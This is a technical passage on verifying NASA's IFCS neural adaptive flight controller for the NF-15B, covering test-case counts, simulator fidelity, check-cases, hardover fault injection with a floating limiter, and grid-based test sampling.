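The pilot selected a failure with a second display function, Dial-a-Gain. The published set has 16 entries, three of which are "no failure". The rest are five positions for the left stabilator (−4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees from trim) and eight canard multipliers (−0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). Counting "no failure" once, the set covers 14 different states of the aircraft.

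A third function, Choose-a-Test, selected the neural network. It offered 13 versions. Five belonged to a sigma-pi design, and two other designs came in four versions each, with different sources for the sideslip signal. The team included the alternatives because it was unsure how good that signal would be. The number of cases is then

$$(5 + 8 + 1) \times 13 = 182$$

The count of 182 cases leaves out everything that varies during a flight. For example, testing two flight conditions, three manoeuvres and five failure times would raise it to 5,460. The timing of the failure matters because the network's weights have a different history at each moment. The count also excludes runs with the network switched off, which are needed for comparison, and the other seven Dial-a-Gain sets that Larson and colleagues mention.

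Bomben and colleagues estimated that there were about 450 configurations in total and noted that confirming each one could require a large programme of ground tests. They limited the tests to 28 combinations, which covered the failures on the published menu with only two network options, learning on and learning off. This was reasonable for a demonstration, because comparing the two options tests the main question, whether adaptation helps. But a result for one version of the network is not evidence about the other versions on the menu.

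### Six cases at West Virginia University

Before the Generation 2 flights, researchers had compared several types of network in simulation. Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, added three networks in turn to the same dynamic-inversion controller:

- EMRAN (Extended Minimal Resource Allocating Networks) creates new neurons where its errors are large, removes neurons it no longer needs, and updates only the most active ones.
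- The single-hidden-layer network has a fixed layer of neurons between its inputs and outputs, and adjusts the weights on both sides of that layer.
- The sigma-pi network was the full form of the design, with the products of inputs that the flight versions left out.

One of the six test cases was a healthy aircraft with pilot inputs. In the other five, a control surface locked: the right stabilator at −4 degrees, with and without pilot inputs; the right stabilator at +8 degrees, without inputs; and the left canard at −4 degrees, with and without inputs. The inputs were doublets, in which the control moves one way and then the other. Every failure occurred 40 seconds into the run, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. Napolitano and colleagues report that the researchers chose the cases after discussion with NASA's technical monitor, and that most of the flight research was due to take place at that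 speed and altitude.

The table gives the standard deviation of the roll-rate error (reference minus measured), in degrees per second, so smaller numbers are better.

| Failure | No network | EMRAN | Sigma-pi | Single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilator at −4°, no inputs | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.69 | 0.92 |
| Stabilator at +8°, no inputs | unstable | 1.30 | unstable | 1.55 |
| Canard at −4°, no inputs | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
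| Canard at −4°, doublets | 4.22 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.06 |

Perhinschi and colleagues concluded that all three networks successfully assisted the controller, with EMRAN slightly ahead. Their figures are less kind to the sigma-pi network. With the stabilator at −4 degrees, its roll error varied more than with no network at all, although its average error was closer to zero and it did reduce the variation in pitch. At +8 degrees it failed to prevent the instability. (The table omits the two cases in which the printed sigma-pi figures are identical on all three axes, even though one aircraft is healthy and the other has a locked stabilator. This is probably a copying error.)

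The +8 degree case is the most informative of the six because it shows the failure size at which some designs stop working. The largest failure on the flight menu was 4 degrees from trim. Perhinschi and colleagues don't state whether they measured their angles from trim or from the surface's neutral position. If they measured from neutral, and trim was near the 3.3 degrees in Bomben's example, their unstable case was only about 5 degrees from trim, or about 1 degree beyond the menu's limit. The networks that flew had different inputs and no products, so they might not have become unstable at the same angle. The result is still a good reason to test failures larger than those on the menu, at least in simulation.

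Running the same failure with and without doublets was also useful, because the doublets gave the network different weights when the failure occurred. Using a single failure time limited what the comparison could show about the effect of earlier learning.

### Deriving tests from accidents

The IFCS list of failures began with those that were practical to imitate on one aircraft, whereas NASA Langley proposed starting from real accidents. In *Aircraft Loss-of-Control*, Belcastro analyses 126 airline loss-of-control accidents between 1979 and 2009, which killed 6,087 people. The set excludes military, private, cargo, charter and corporate flights, and Russian aircraft, whose accident reports generally lacked detail.

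System faults, failures and errors played a part in 57 of the accidents, inappropriate crew responses in 54, and snow or icing in 28. Adding up Belcastro's table of the order of events shows that 111 accidents involved at least two factors and 71 at least three, though some later factors were consequences of earlier ones, such as a stall after icing. Testing a controller only with a single fault in steady flight still leaves out the sequence of events that usually leads to a crash.

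Belcastro found 52 different sequences and condensed them into seven general ones, which represent 112 of the accidents. The later paper on validation derives 60 test scenarios from the same accidents and a list of ten possible future risks. For each scenario, it recommends some combination of analysis, batch simulation, piloted simulation and flights with small-scale aircraft.

Each scenario is a family of tests. In one scenario, a control surface jams, loses effectiveness or works in reverse. The pilot then does nothing, reacts late, reacts ineffectively or makes matters worse, and the aircraft enters an upset such as a stall. The scenario applies to take-off, approach and cruise. Three kinds of failure, four pilot responses and three phases of flight make 36 cases, and varying the angle of the jam adds more.

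Setting these scenarios beside the published IFCS menu shows what the menu omitted:

| Condition | Accident-based scenarios | IFCS menu |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed surface | Any position from neutral to full deflection | Left stabilator only, within 4° of trim |
| Lost effectiveness | 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent | No separate setting |
| Missing surface | Included | None |
| Reversed surface | Included | Canard schedule only |
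| Engine or sensor failure | Included | None |
| Phase of flight | Take-off, approach and cruise | 15,000 to 35,000 ft only |
| Combinations | Up to four factors, including weather and crew errors | One failure at a time |

The envelope limits excluded other conditions that matter in accidents. Stalls or similar departures from controlled flight occurred in 49 of the 126 accidents, but the IFCS disengaged at an angle of attack of 12 degrees. The limits also excluded flight below 15,000 feet, though a pilot with a jammed stabilator eventually has to land. Some of these conditions had to be left out of flights with a crew on board, but simulation could have covered many of them.

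Belcastro reports that the scenarios cover 115 of the 126 accidents, or 91.3 per cent. However, the scenarios came from those same accidents, so high coverage was likely. A stronger check would be to write scenarios from the older accidents and count how many of the newer accidents they cover. The figure also measures coverage by type of event, so the worst version of a covered type can still go untested. Belcastro calls the scenarios preliminary and recommends that a working group agree on a fuller set of accidents and risks. A later paper by Belcastro, Newman and colleagues still lists developing such test scenarios as planned work.

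### Stating the coverage criteria in advance

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, on a simpler controller, of writing down the rule for choosing faults before running the tests. ROSACE is an openly available model of an autopilot that controls an airliner's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. It has fixed control laws and no neural network, and the faults studied are in its sensors.

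The criteria cover the number of faults and the size of each. The vertical-speed sensor, the airspeed sensor or both can fail. Sensor noise has five levels, from normal operation to noise about as strong as the signal. In a "ramp-down" fault, the reading sinks steadily towards zero, at either a slow or a fast rate. Either sensor can ramp down alone, which gives four cases, or both can ramp down together, which gives another four. A model checker generates scenarios to meet the criteria, and a simulator runs them with the full model of the aircraft.

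The controller had to meet four requirements when the aircraft began a climb: settle in time, not overshoot, rise quickly enough and end close to the target. It met all four at the normal noise level of 35 decibels (a higher figure means a cleaner signal). At 25 decibels it no longer settled in time or ended close enough to the target, and at 15 decibels it also overshot. The first failure therefore occurs somewhere between 35 and 25 decibels. Tests at the stabilator positions on the IFCS menu can show where failure begins in the same way only if the controller fails at one of those positions.

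For a learning controller, these criteria would need a third part covering what the controller had learned before the fault occurred. ROSACE has no weights to vary, so every run can start from the same steady flight condition.

The study also falls short of its own criteria in two ways. The criteria require testing a version that has three copies of each sensor and a voting system with zero, one, two and three faulty copies. Bozzano and colleagues report results only for zero and one, explaining that the voting can't mask more than one faulty copy. They also define a second manoeuvre, a change of airspeed, but give results only for the climb.

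## Running the tests on simulators of rising fidelity

Once a team has chosen its flight conditions and failures, it has to decide which simulator to run them on. A desktop computer can simulate a stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim in a few seconds, using a handful of equations to model the F-15. A laboratory can also run the same case with a pilot, a cockpit and the real research computer. The desktop simulation is useful only if it models whatever might go wrong.

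Simulation matters more for a learning controller than for a conventional one, because mathematical proof covers less of its behaviour. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the IFCS project tried to settle questions of stability with Lyapunov methods, but the results were inconclusive. Even a successful proof shows only that the errors are bounded. According to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, the theory does not give the size of the bound or how long the errors take to settle within it, so engineers have to measure both.

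### From a desktop model to a moving cockpit

Jacklin and colleagues rank simulator types by cost and fidelity, from a linear desktop model at the low end to a moving cockpit at the high end.

| Simulator | What it adds | Example of a fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Linear desktop model | The control laws and a simplified aircraft | Learning so fast that the weights oscillate |
| Nonlinear workstation model | Realistic aerodynamics, actuators and sensor errors | Commands faster than an actuator can follow |
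| Hardware in the loop | Real flight computers, data buses and often a cockpit | Delay between computers |
| Aircraft in the loop | Real actuators, wiring and sensor noise | Two signals swapped in the wiring |
| Moving cockpit | Some of the physical sensations of flight | A jolt that disturbs the pilot's control |

The desktop model uses the equation $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ from the previous section. An engineer can switch to the matrices of a damaged aircraft during a run, then repeat the run with greater damage until the controller loses stability. This is a quick way to compare learning algorithms and tune their gains.

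In a linear model, doubling every input doubles the response. A jammed control surface breaks that rule because it adds a constant moment even when the pilot commands nothing. Jacklin and colleagues give a stuck rudder as an example of a failure that a linear model cannot express. An engineer can add the constant by hand, but the model's matrices still describe only small movements around steady flight. The controller is also nonlinear, since it multiplies measured signals by weights that depend on earlier signals.

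A nonlinear workstation model removes some of these simplifications. For example, a real actuator has a maximum speed. If the network commands a faster movement, the control surface lags behind, the error persists, and the network keeps learning from an error that no set of weights can remove. Engineers usually drive this model with scripted inputs such as steps, doublets and frequency sweeps, in which the stick oscillates faster and faster. Jacklin and colleagues consider detailed models of the airflow and the flexing airframe worth building only after simpler runs have shown that the learning basically works.

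The next gain in realism comes from the flight computers. Computers differ in their numerical routines and in how they handle exceptions, such as a division by zero, so code that runs well on a workstation may behave differently on the aircraft. Connecting several computers also introduces delay. A simple feedback loop shows why this matters:

$$\dot{y}(t) = -K\,y(t - \tau)$$

Here $y$ is an error, $K$ is the feedback gain and $\tau$ is the delay before the correction takes effect. In a model with no delay, the error dies away for any positive gain, so every positive gain looks safe. Once the delay is included, the loop is stable only if $K\tau < \pi/2$. At 62.5 milliseconds, the longer of the two IFCS delays mentioned earlier, the limit on $K$ is about 25 per second. Burken and Larson include data latency and sample rate among the project's validation tests. Once engineers have measured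 a delay, they can add it to the desktop model and return to desktop runs, which need fewer resources.

In aircraft-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect the parked aircraft to a computer model of its flight. They can also use an "iron bird", a ground rig that supplies actuators, flight wiring and some of the structure's vibration. This lets them check every interface and its timing.

A moving cockpit makes a simulator more realistic for the pilot, but if its flight computers are only software models, it can miss a timing fault that a stationary cockpit with real computers would expose. Ranking simulators by fidelity is therefore only a rough guide. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) divides the middle levels slightly differently, with a separate level for a simulator containing only the target flight computer.

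In all of these simulators, even those with a complete F-15 in the loop, a computer calculates the lift and drag instead of real air producing them. If the aerodynamic data are wrong, the results at every level can agree and still be wrong. A simulator built on the square-nozzle data would have made the 1999 network look correct, no matter how much real hardware the engineers connected to it.

### Why most runs belong on cheap simulators

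Jacklin and colleagues advise using the lowest-fidelity test bed as much as possible to keep costs down. The previous section's example came to 5,460 cases. If each lasts 30 seconds, running them once on flight hardware takes 45.5 hours, plus the time to reset the simulator between runs. Flight computers run in real time and there are few of them, while a workstation model can run faster than real time and a team can run many copies at once.

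The simplest simulator is adequate only if it models the effect under test. A desktop model is enough to reject a learning algorithm that fails even on a simple aircraft, but not to show that an actuator can keep up with the network's commands. Jacklin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing linear results with nonlinear ones to check that the conclusions still hold.

The cases near the edge of stability are the most useful to repeat. Suppose the desktop model becomes unstable when a stabilator jams 7 degrees from trim, but the nonlinear model becomes unstable at 5 degrees. Repeating only the 2-degree case would hide the difference, because both models are stable there. After repeating the cases near 7 degrees, the team would know that the desktop results were too optimistic and could decide which other cases needed the nonlinear model.

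Finding faults early also leaves more freedom to fix them. Jacklin warns that the expense of high-fidelity simulation and a lack of time may lead a team to reject code changes it wants and limit what the software does instead.

### One test case on three computers

Moving a controller from a desktop model to flight hardware can introduce errors of its own. The IFCS team guarded against them with the check-case described earlier. In the process that Larson and colleagues describe, the stage at which a mismatch first appeared would point to its cause:

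1. In Simulink, on the machine that would generate the C code, a mismatch would suggest that its set-up differed from that of the developer who supplied the check-case.
2. They generated the C code and ran the same case on an ordinary host computer, usually a Unix machine. A new mismatch would point to the code generation or the compiler.
3. On the research computer, with a PC imitating the data buses, a new mismatch could come from the hand-written layer, the processor or the conversion of signals for the bus.

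A single comparison between the original model and the finished system could show the same wrong output without showing where it arose.

The final comparison needs a tolerance because the bus rounds Simulink's 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values. Suppose the bus has to represent roll rates from −300 to +300 degrees per second, the limits of the larger flight envelope. The steps between values are then

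$$\frac{600}{65{,}536} \approx 0.0092 \text{ degrees per second}$$

and rounding can shift a reading by up to half a step.

A rounding error of this size hardly matters for a conventional controller with fixed gains, but a learning controller can accumulate it. The network in the earlier example has one weight, an adaptation gain of 1 and a basis function of 1. Suppose it also has a dead zone that ignores errors below 0.1 degrees per second but passes larger ones in full. With an error of 0.0995, the Simulink version does not learn. The version on the research computer uses the error rounded to the nearest step, 0.1007, so it does learn. If the error persists for ten seconds, the two weights will differ by about 1, although both programs are correct.

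The team therefore has to choose a tolerance to suit the length and content of the check-case. It should be loose enough that the team doesn't waste time investigating harmless rounding, but tight enough to catch real mistakes. A tolerance of 1 degree per second, for example, would hide a 1 per cent scaling error at any roll rate below 100 degrees per second. Comparing the weights as well as the commands would help, because two sets of weights can differ widely before the commands do.

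A matching result does not mean that the design is good, because the expected outputs come from the same design. The Generation 2 network could have passed all three stages and still oscillated in flight.

### The formal Generation 2a tests

Early on, NASA planned to test the IFCS software on a ground bench, install it in the aircraft, and then fly it in a limited envelope. For Generation 2a, project staff at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, where the aircraft was based, did the formal verification and validation themselves. They used a simulator that modelled the aircraft's motion in six degrees of freedom (three directions of travel and three axes of rotation). It had a cockpit with a working copy of the pilot's display, a projected outside view, and connections to the research computer and the aircraft's central computer. In Jacklin's ranking, this is hardware-in-the-loop simulation.

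The procedure for each "shall" requirement contained a simulation script to supply the inputs, and files to record the outputs. Larson and colleagues report that the scripts made the results more repeatable and the work faster.

In a hypothetical example, the requirement is that the system shall return to the conventional control laws when the angle of attack exceeds 12 degrees. The script trims the simulated aircraft at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, engages the network and moves the stick steadily back. The output file records the angle of attack and the disengagement signal. The test passes if the signal appears within a stated number of frames after the angle exceeds 12 degrees.

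In the real tests, the team recorded the requirement number with each result so that readers could trace any requirement to its evidence. A witness to a test can confirm that the engineers followed the procedure and applied the criterion honestly, but not that the criterion was the right one.

The team divided the tests by each member's expertise. The tests rechecked faults corrected since earlier versions and covered new requirements, the data bus, the recording memory and the configuration files. They also included path coverage, simulated structural loads and pilot evaluations.

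One group of tests compared an all-software simulation with one that used the real research computer. The engineers compared them first without a neural network, then with each of the three networks on a healthy aircraft, and then with simulated failures. If the two simulations differ with no network running, the cause must be in the rest of the simulation or its connections. In the published example, a script moved the stick and rudder pedals in doublets, and the engineers compared the aircraft's motion, its surface positions and the network's commands. This test is more demanding than playing a fixed list of inputs to the controller, because any difference in a command changes the simulated motion, which changes what the network learns.

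In failure modes and effects testing, engineers deliberately introduce a fault in the control system, such as a lost signal, and check its consequences. Burken and Larson list tests of out-of-range inputs and of the logic that detects a fault, identifies it and switches to another mode. The network is supposed to help with a jammed stabilator, but a broken data connection may make its help unsafe, so the correct response to that fault may be to disconnect the network.

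### Which discrepancies the team fixed

The team wrote a discrepancy report for every failed test and classified the problem as a required fix, a minor limitation, or something a change in procedure could work around. Testing normally continued after a failure. The engineers would have stopped it only for an unacceptable fault that needed a new operational flight program, and Larson and colleagues report that there were none.

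By continuing to test, the team got a full list of problems before changing anything. Most results therefore described the software before the team corrected some faults through the configuration files and reran a subset of the tests.

The team accepted some other discrepancies that would have needed a new flight program to fix. It judged them minor, kept the reports open against the system, and relied on procedures to work around them. Larson and colleagues group the faults by remedy and do not describe each one, so a reader cannot judge independently whether they were all minor. The decision to fix or accept a fault depended partly on its severity and partly on which file it was in. A wrong gain in a configuration file was easier to correct than an equally small mistake in compiled code. Jacklin had warned about a similar pressure.

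Corrections that are easy to make carry their own risk. The team used a tool to replace the modified configuration files, recalculate their checksums and package them for the research computer. A checksum is a number computed from a file's contents and used to detect changes during transfer. Burken and Larson describe a similar check on the settings of the safety monitors. The flight computers recalculated the checksum when the pilot first engaged the research mode, and locked the pilot out of that mode if the result did not match.

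A checksum protects against a damaged file, but not against a wrong value. If an engineer types a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the tool calculates the checksum from the wrong gain, and the file passes the check. Only a test of the controller's behaviour can find the mistake.

Choosing which tests to repeat is also harder for a learning controller. A new setting for the recording memory should not affect how the aircraft flies, but a new dead zone in the roll network changes when that network learns. This changes its later commands and the aircraft's motion, which feeds into the pitch and yaw networks. Repeating only the roll tests would miss the effects on pitch and yaw, so the safe choice is to repeat the failure cases on all three axes. If that takes too long on the hardware, the team can run them all on a workstation, then repeat the cases whose results changed most on the full simulator.

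### What a scripted requirement can leave out

Engineers can easily script a test for "disengage above 12 degrees" because the requirement includes a pass mark. "Adapt adequately to a jammed stabilator" does not include one, so the result can depend on the mark the engineers choose. In the West Virginia simulations, for example, the sigma-pi network reduced the average roll error but increased its variation, so whether it counted as an improvement would have depended on which measure the requirement used.

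The length of the script can matter just as much. If a growing weight raises the gain $K$ by 1 every second, starting from 3, in the earlier feedback loop with a delay of 62.5 milliseconds, $K$ reaches 13 after ten seconds. At that gain, an error overshoots a little but dies away about twice as fast as it did at the start, so the adaptation would look successful in a ten-second test. After about 22 seconds, $K$ passes 25 and the loop becomes unstable. The Generation 2 fault was of this kind, since its growing weight acted like a rising feedback gain.

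Gain scheduling, an older form of adaptation, suits scripted tests better. Engineers calculate several sets of gains before flight, and the computer chooses among them according to speed, altitude or other conditions. A script can test every stored set, though it must also check the values between them if the computer interpolates. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, notes that gain scheduling had brought partial adaptation into use, but controllers with learning algorithms had not been deployed commercially.

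*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, argues that demonstrating correct behaviour of the whole system matters more than checking predefined requirements alone. It proposes verifying that a system can acquire knowledge and apply it more widely. For a flight controller, engineers could let the network learn in one manoeuvre and then score it in another that the designers had not used for tuning. They would still need a numerical pass mark, but the test would penalise weights that work only in the manoeuvre that produced them.

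The clearest numerical requirements in the IFCS concerned safety. A disengagement was allowed to disturb the aircraft by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, and the flight computers enforced this partly by limiting how fast the network's commands could change. Burken and Larson conclude that the project achieved its verification and validation by limiting the size of the signals from the research computer. They also record that this limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Each disconnection met the requirement if the jolt stayed within the limits, even if the network had been responding correctly to the failure and the pilot still needed its help.

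## Injecting network faults throughout a manoeuvre

The limits on a disengagement had to hold even if the network issued a violently wrong command. The team could not list all the weights that might produce such a command, so it simulated the command directly, without specifying a cause.

Burken and Larson report that the project assumed any signal from the single research computer might "go hard over" at any time. A hardover is a network fault that drives a control surface rapidly towards its limit and holds it there. A programming error, a broken circuit or a bad set of weights could each cause one, and the aircraft would respond in the same way to all three. The engineers could therefore test for hardovers by overwriting the network's roll, pitch and yaw commands and observing the aircraft's response, a much smaller task than searching the combinations of 23 weights.

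Burken and Larson add that a second research computer would have changed the verification task. Comparing the outputs of two computers can reveal a hardware fault in one of them, but it would not reveal a wrong command that both copies of the same network had learned to produce.

### Why the team treated a hardover as the worst fault

A sudden, sustained command can injure the pilot and overload the airframe before anyone reacts. Bomben and colleagues explain that the planned manoeuvres were well within the aircraft's capabilities, but that the simulated failures, and the recoveries from them, put the control surfaces in unusual combinations. These could load one part of the structure heavily even when the load factor for the whole aircraft looked harmless.

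The envelope limits did not give enough protection. In one simulation described by Larson and colleagues, a nose-up hardover made the envelope monitor disconnect the network at 6 g (their table of limits gives 5 g, and they don't explain the difference). The nose was still swinging upwards, so the load factor kept rising to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll case, the monitor never disconnected the network because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

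The team responded with a "floating limiter", which lets each network command change at any speed within a window that can itself move only slowly. If a command stays at the edge of the window for more than a fraction of a second, or passes a fixed outer limit, the flight computers disconnect the network. The limiter reduced the peak in the pitch case from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

### Forty runs for one manoeuvre

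The effect of a hardover depends on what the aircraft is doing when it strikes. In level flight the structure has load to spare, but in a hard turn the same command adds to a load that is already high. The engineers used three manoeuvres that the project also used to clear the aircraft's structural loads:

- a full 360-degree roll at 1 g, with the stick halfway to its stop
- a wind-up turn, which the pilot tightens steadily, to 4 g
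- a loaded roll reversal, in which the aircraft rolls from a bank on one side to a bank on the other while pulling 3 g.

In each run, a script flew one manoeuvre and inserted the hardover in a single frame. The next run repeated the manoeuvre with the hardover half a second later, and this continued to the end of the manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If all three manoeuvres lasted 20 seconds, flying them with each of the 14 aircraft states on the failure menu would take 1,680 runs for one version of the network at one flight condition, which is practical with batch simulation.

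Bomben and colleagues describe a mathematical model by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the airframe during each run. If any load exceeded 80 per cent of design limit load, the team did not fly that test condition, except when the scripted stick movements had partly caused the excess.

Larson and colleagues explain the 80 per cent figure as a margin for uncertainty in the loads model and the adaptive algorithm. At that setting, a real load could be 25 per cent higher than predicted before it reached the design limit. The 2006 flights had used 70 per cent, which allows an error of about 43 per cent. The margin was needed. Bomben and colleagues report that engineers had to adjust the model's limits after comparing its predictions with flight measurements, and that the model was judged in retrospect not accurate enough to serve as an onboard safety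 monitor.

### Peaks with and without the limiter

Larson and colleagues publish two examples in which the aircraft already had a simulated failure when the hardover occurred, 15 seconds into level flight at 1 g.

| | Canard multiplier −0.5 | Left stabilator locked at trim |
|---|---|---|
| Peak vertical load factor, no limiter | 11 g | 8.5 g |
| Peak vertical load factor, with limiter | about 2.5 g | about 2.5 g |
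| Peak sideways load factor, no limiter | 2.5 g | 1.75 g |
| Peak sideways load factor, with limiter | under 0.25 g | under 0.25 g |
| Vertical shear on forward fuselage, no limiter | over 200% of design limit load | over 150% |
| Vertical shear on forward fuselage, with limiter | well below 80% | well below 80% |

The pilots' limit was 2 g above or below trimmed flight. A peak of 2.5 g is 1.5 g above trim, so it was within the limit.

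The captions for the canard example give a multiplier of −0.5 and failure number 28, but in the failure table number 28 is a multiplier of 0, and −0.5 is number 26. The captions also give a limit setting to which that table applies, so a different set of failures cannot explain the mismatch. The conference version by Larson and colleagues has the same error. The failure number is probably the mistake, since the text and both captions give −0.5. If the multiplier was 0, the 11 g peak came from a milder failure than the one named. The stabilator captions match the table, but the text places that failure at "−0.5 s", which looks like a slip carried over from the canard multiplier.

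The size of the improvement leaves little doubt that the limiter works against a hardover. The results are weaker evidence for its settings, because the team tuned them in the same simulator until they met the load and acceleration limits. A setting can pass at the instants used for tuning and do slightly worse between them. Shifting every injection by a quarter of a second would test the settings at 40 instants that the team hadn't used for tuning.

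### Scripted stick movements and false alarms

In a few cases, those with the largest stabilator locks and canard multipliers, the limiter disconnected the network even though there was no hardover. Larson and colleagues report that this happened within a few frames of engagement or partway through the manoeuvre, usually because the pitch command moved too fast.

The scripts were a likely cause, because a script moves the stick by the same amount at the same time whatever the aircraft does. An aircraft with reduced stability drifts away from the intended manoeuvre, the tracking error grows, and the network responds with large, fast commands. A pilot would have corrected the drift early. According to Larson and colleagues, pilots could compensate for the reduced stability and for the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation with the largest stabilator lock.

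These false alarms also spoiled the test. If the limiter disconnects the network 3 seconds into a 20-second manoeuvre, more than 30 of the 40 planned hardovers come from a disconnected network. The loads in those runs would look excellent, but they couldn't be used to judge the protection.

The engineers therefore replaced the scripts with recordings of a pilot's stick movements. They also used recorded inputs to repeat runs in which loads exceeded the 80 per cent limit and the scripted inputs seemed partly responsible. If the loads then stayed within the limit, the team flew the condition.

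Using a recording makes the test better up to the hardover, because it contains the small corrections that keep a damaged aircraft in the manoeuvre. The fault therefore strikes an aircraft in a realistic state with the network still connected. After the hardover, the recorded inputs are as unresponsive to the fault as a script, since they come from a pilot who didn't experience one. This hardly matters for the first peak, because the limiter allows a pitch command to stay at the edge of its window for only a tenth of a second, which is less time than a pilot needs to react. It matters more for the recovery, when a real pilot might steady the aircraft or make the oscillation worse.

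The weakness is in how the team chose which runs to repeat. A failed run could be repeated with gentler inputs, but the published rule does not require a passed run to be repeated with rougher ones, so any remaining errors would all be towards approving flight. Each recording also represents only one pilot on one attempt, and the largest stabilator lock was the case in which a different pilot might have fallen into an oscillation. Choosing several recordings in advance, including some poor ones, and requiring all of them to stay within 80 per cent would have removed most of this objection.

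### What half-second timing covers

Varying when the fault starts during a manoeuvre is a form of test coverage, where the items to cover are the possible start times. The controller ran at 80 frames a second, so a 20-second manoeuvre has 1,600 possible start times. The runs tested 40 of them, or 2.5 per cent.

That is better than it sounds, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose that the peak load varies with the moment of injection like the top of a cosine wave with a period of 4 seconds. The worst moment is never more than 0.25 seconds from a tested one, and at that distance the load is

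$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi \times 0.25}{4}\right) \approx 0.92$$

of its true maximum. A condition that scored 80 per cent could then really reach 87 per cent, which is still below the design limit. Fast rolls deserve a finer interval. At 100 degrees per second, the aircraft turns through 50 degrees between one injection and the next.

Forty runs test one hardover at each of 40 instants. A hardover can occur in roll, pitch or yaw and in either direction, so testing all six cases at each instant would take 240 runs for the same manoeuvre.

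The runs also covered little of what the network might have learned, because both published examples used the same version of the network and each script produces only one history of weights. This gap is minor for a hardover, because the injected command replaces the network's command. The weights affect the result only through the state the aircraft has reached when the fault is injected.

### Slow, oscillating and plausible faults

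A hardover is the worst fault for an aircraft without the floating limiter, but a slower fault may be worse once the limiter is in place. Napolitano and colleagues noted during the design work that a command could grow slowly without the moving window detecting it, so they added the fixed outer limit.

The settings that Larson and colleagues publish show how far such a command could go. The network's pitch command is an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. With a stabilator locked at trim and the aircraft settled again, a command can jump by 52 before it meets the edge of the window. The edge then moves by 90 each second, and the network is disconnected after a tenth of a second. A hardover therefore reaches about

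$$52 + 90 \times 0.1 = 61$$

degrees per second squared. A command that rises by 85 each second never meets the edge. Only the outer limit of 300 stops it, after about 3.5 seconds, when it is nearly five times as large as the hardover was allowed to become.

The real danger would be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the error controller would oppose the growing command and the limits on angle of attack and load factor would probably disconnect the network much sooner. However, those limits acted too late against a hardover. Simulating a ramp instead of a jump with the same scripts could have shown how much later than necessary they would act in that case.

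In one simulator session with a healthy aircraft, recorded on a sample test card in the conference paper, four of the yaw network's weights grew slowly throughout, and the yaw command grew with them. The weights stayed well below one, and disconnecting the network changed the yaw rate by no more than 0.7 degrees per second. The result was acceptable for the length of that session.

An oscillating command can also stay inside the window. Larson and colleagues accept fast changes there because the command does not stay in one direction long enough to cause problems, which is reasonable for structural loads but less so for handling. Under the window rule that Napolitano and colleagues give, a pitch command could swing by 25 degrees per second squared either way, once every two seconds, without reaching the edge of the window. If nothing opposed it, the pitch rate would swing by about 8 degrees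 per second each way, which would make close formation flying very hard. Larger oscillations could also avoid a disconnection, because the count towards it returns to zero whenever the command moves back from the edge. Burken and colleagues state that Generation 2a had the same delay between computers that had helped to cause the oscillations of Generation 2, so this kind of fault was worth injecting.

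The hardest faults to inject are commands that look like successful adaptation. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a flight test with a canard multiplier of −1.5, three times the most negative value on the published menu. Adaptation at first made the aircraft safer. The gain of the pitch loop could fall by 44 per cent before the aircraft became unstable, compared with 18 per cent without adaptation.

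The pilot then repeated a frequency sweep without resetting the weights, which kept changing until one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before, so the error the network was reducing had fallen. But the gain had risen again, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies, and Bosworth warns that further growth could eventually have excited vibrations in the structure. The fast part of the sweep would not occur in normal flight, although Bosworth thinks gusts or abrupt manoeuvres might have a similar effect.

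Such a fault begins without a jump in the command, so there is no specific moment to inject it. Peak load is also the wrong pass criterion, because the stability margin can shrink while the loads stay low. A suitable test would let the network learn through a long series of manoeuvres, freeze the weights at several points, and calculate the margin at each. Bosworth calculated it after the flight, using the recorded weights.

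## Sampling the input space with grids, Monte Carlo runs and search

Injecting a hardover every half-second tests one continuous quantity, the time of the fault, at evenly spaced values. With a damaged aircraft, many such quantities vary at once, including speed, altitude, the angle of the jammed surface and sensor errors. Engineers can step through all of them on a grid, draw their values at random, or use the result of each run to choose the next. Jacklin and colleagues described tools for all three methods in 2005.

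### Every combination on a grid

NASA was then developing a MATLAB program called the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test (ANCT). The engineer lists the parameters to vary, with a minimum, maximum and step size for each, and defines success and failure. ANCT runs the Simulink model with every combination of values and stores the inputs and outputs in a database.

ANCT evaluates each run over a window the engineer chooses, either a span of time or the period when some condition holds. The engineer can measure the jolt with a window just after the failure, or what the network has learned with a window 20 seconds later. ANCT marks each run's outputs as pass or fail and scores how badly they broke the limits. The engineer supplies the scoring function, so it could also rank the passing runs by how close they came to failing.

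The number of runs is the number of values per parameter raised to the power of the number of parameters. Take six parameters for the F-15: Mach number, altitude, stabilator angle, time of failure, adaptation gain and the delay between computers. At five values each, the grid needs

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

runs, or about 130 hours if each lasts 30 seconds and the simulator runs in real time. A seventh parameter raises the total to 78,125. Halving the step size of the original six gives nine values each and 531,441 runs. (NASA researchers later reduced this cost by covering only combinations of a few parameters at a time.)

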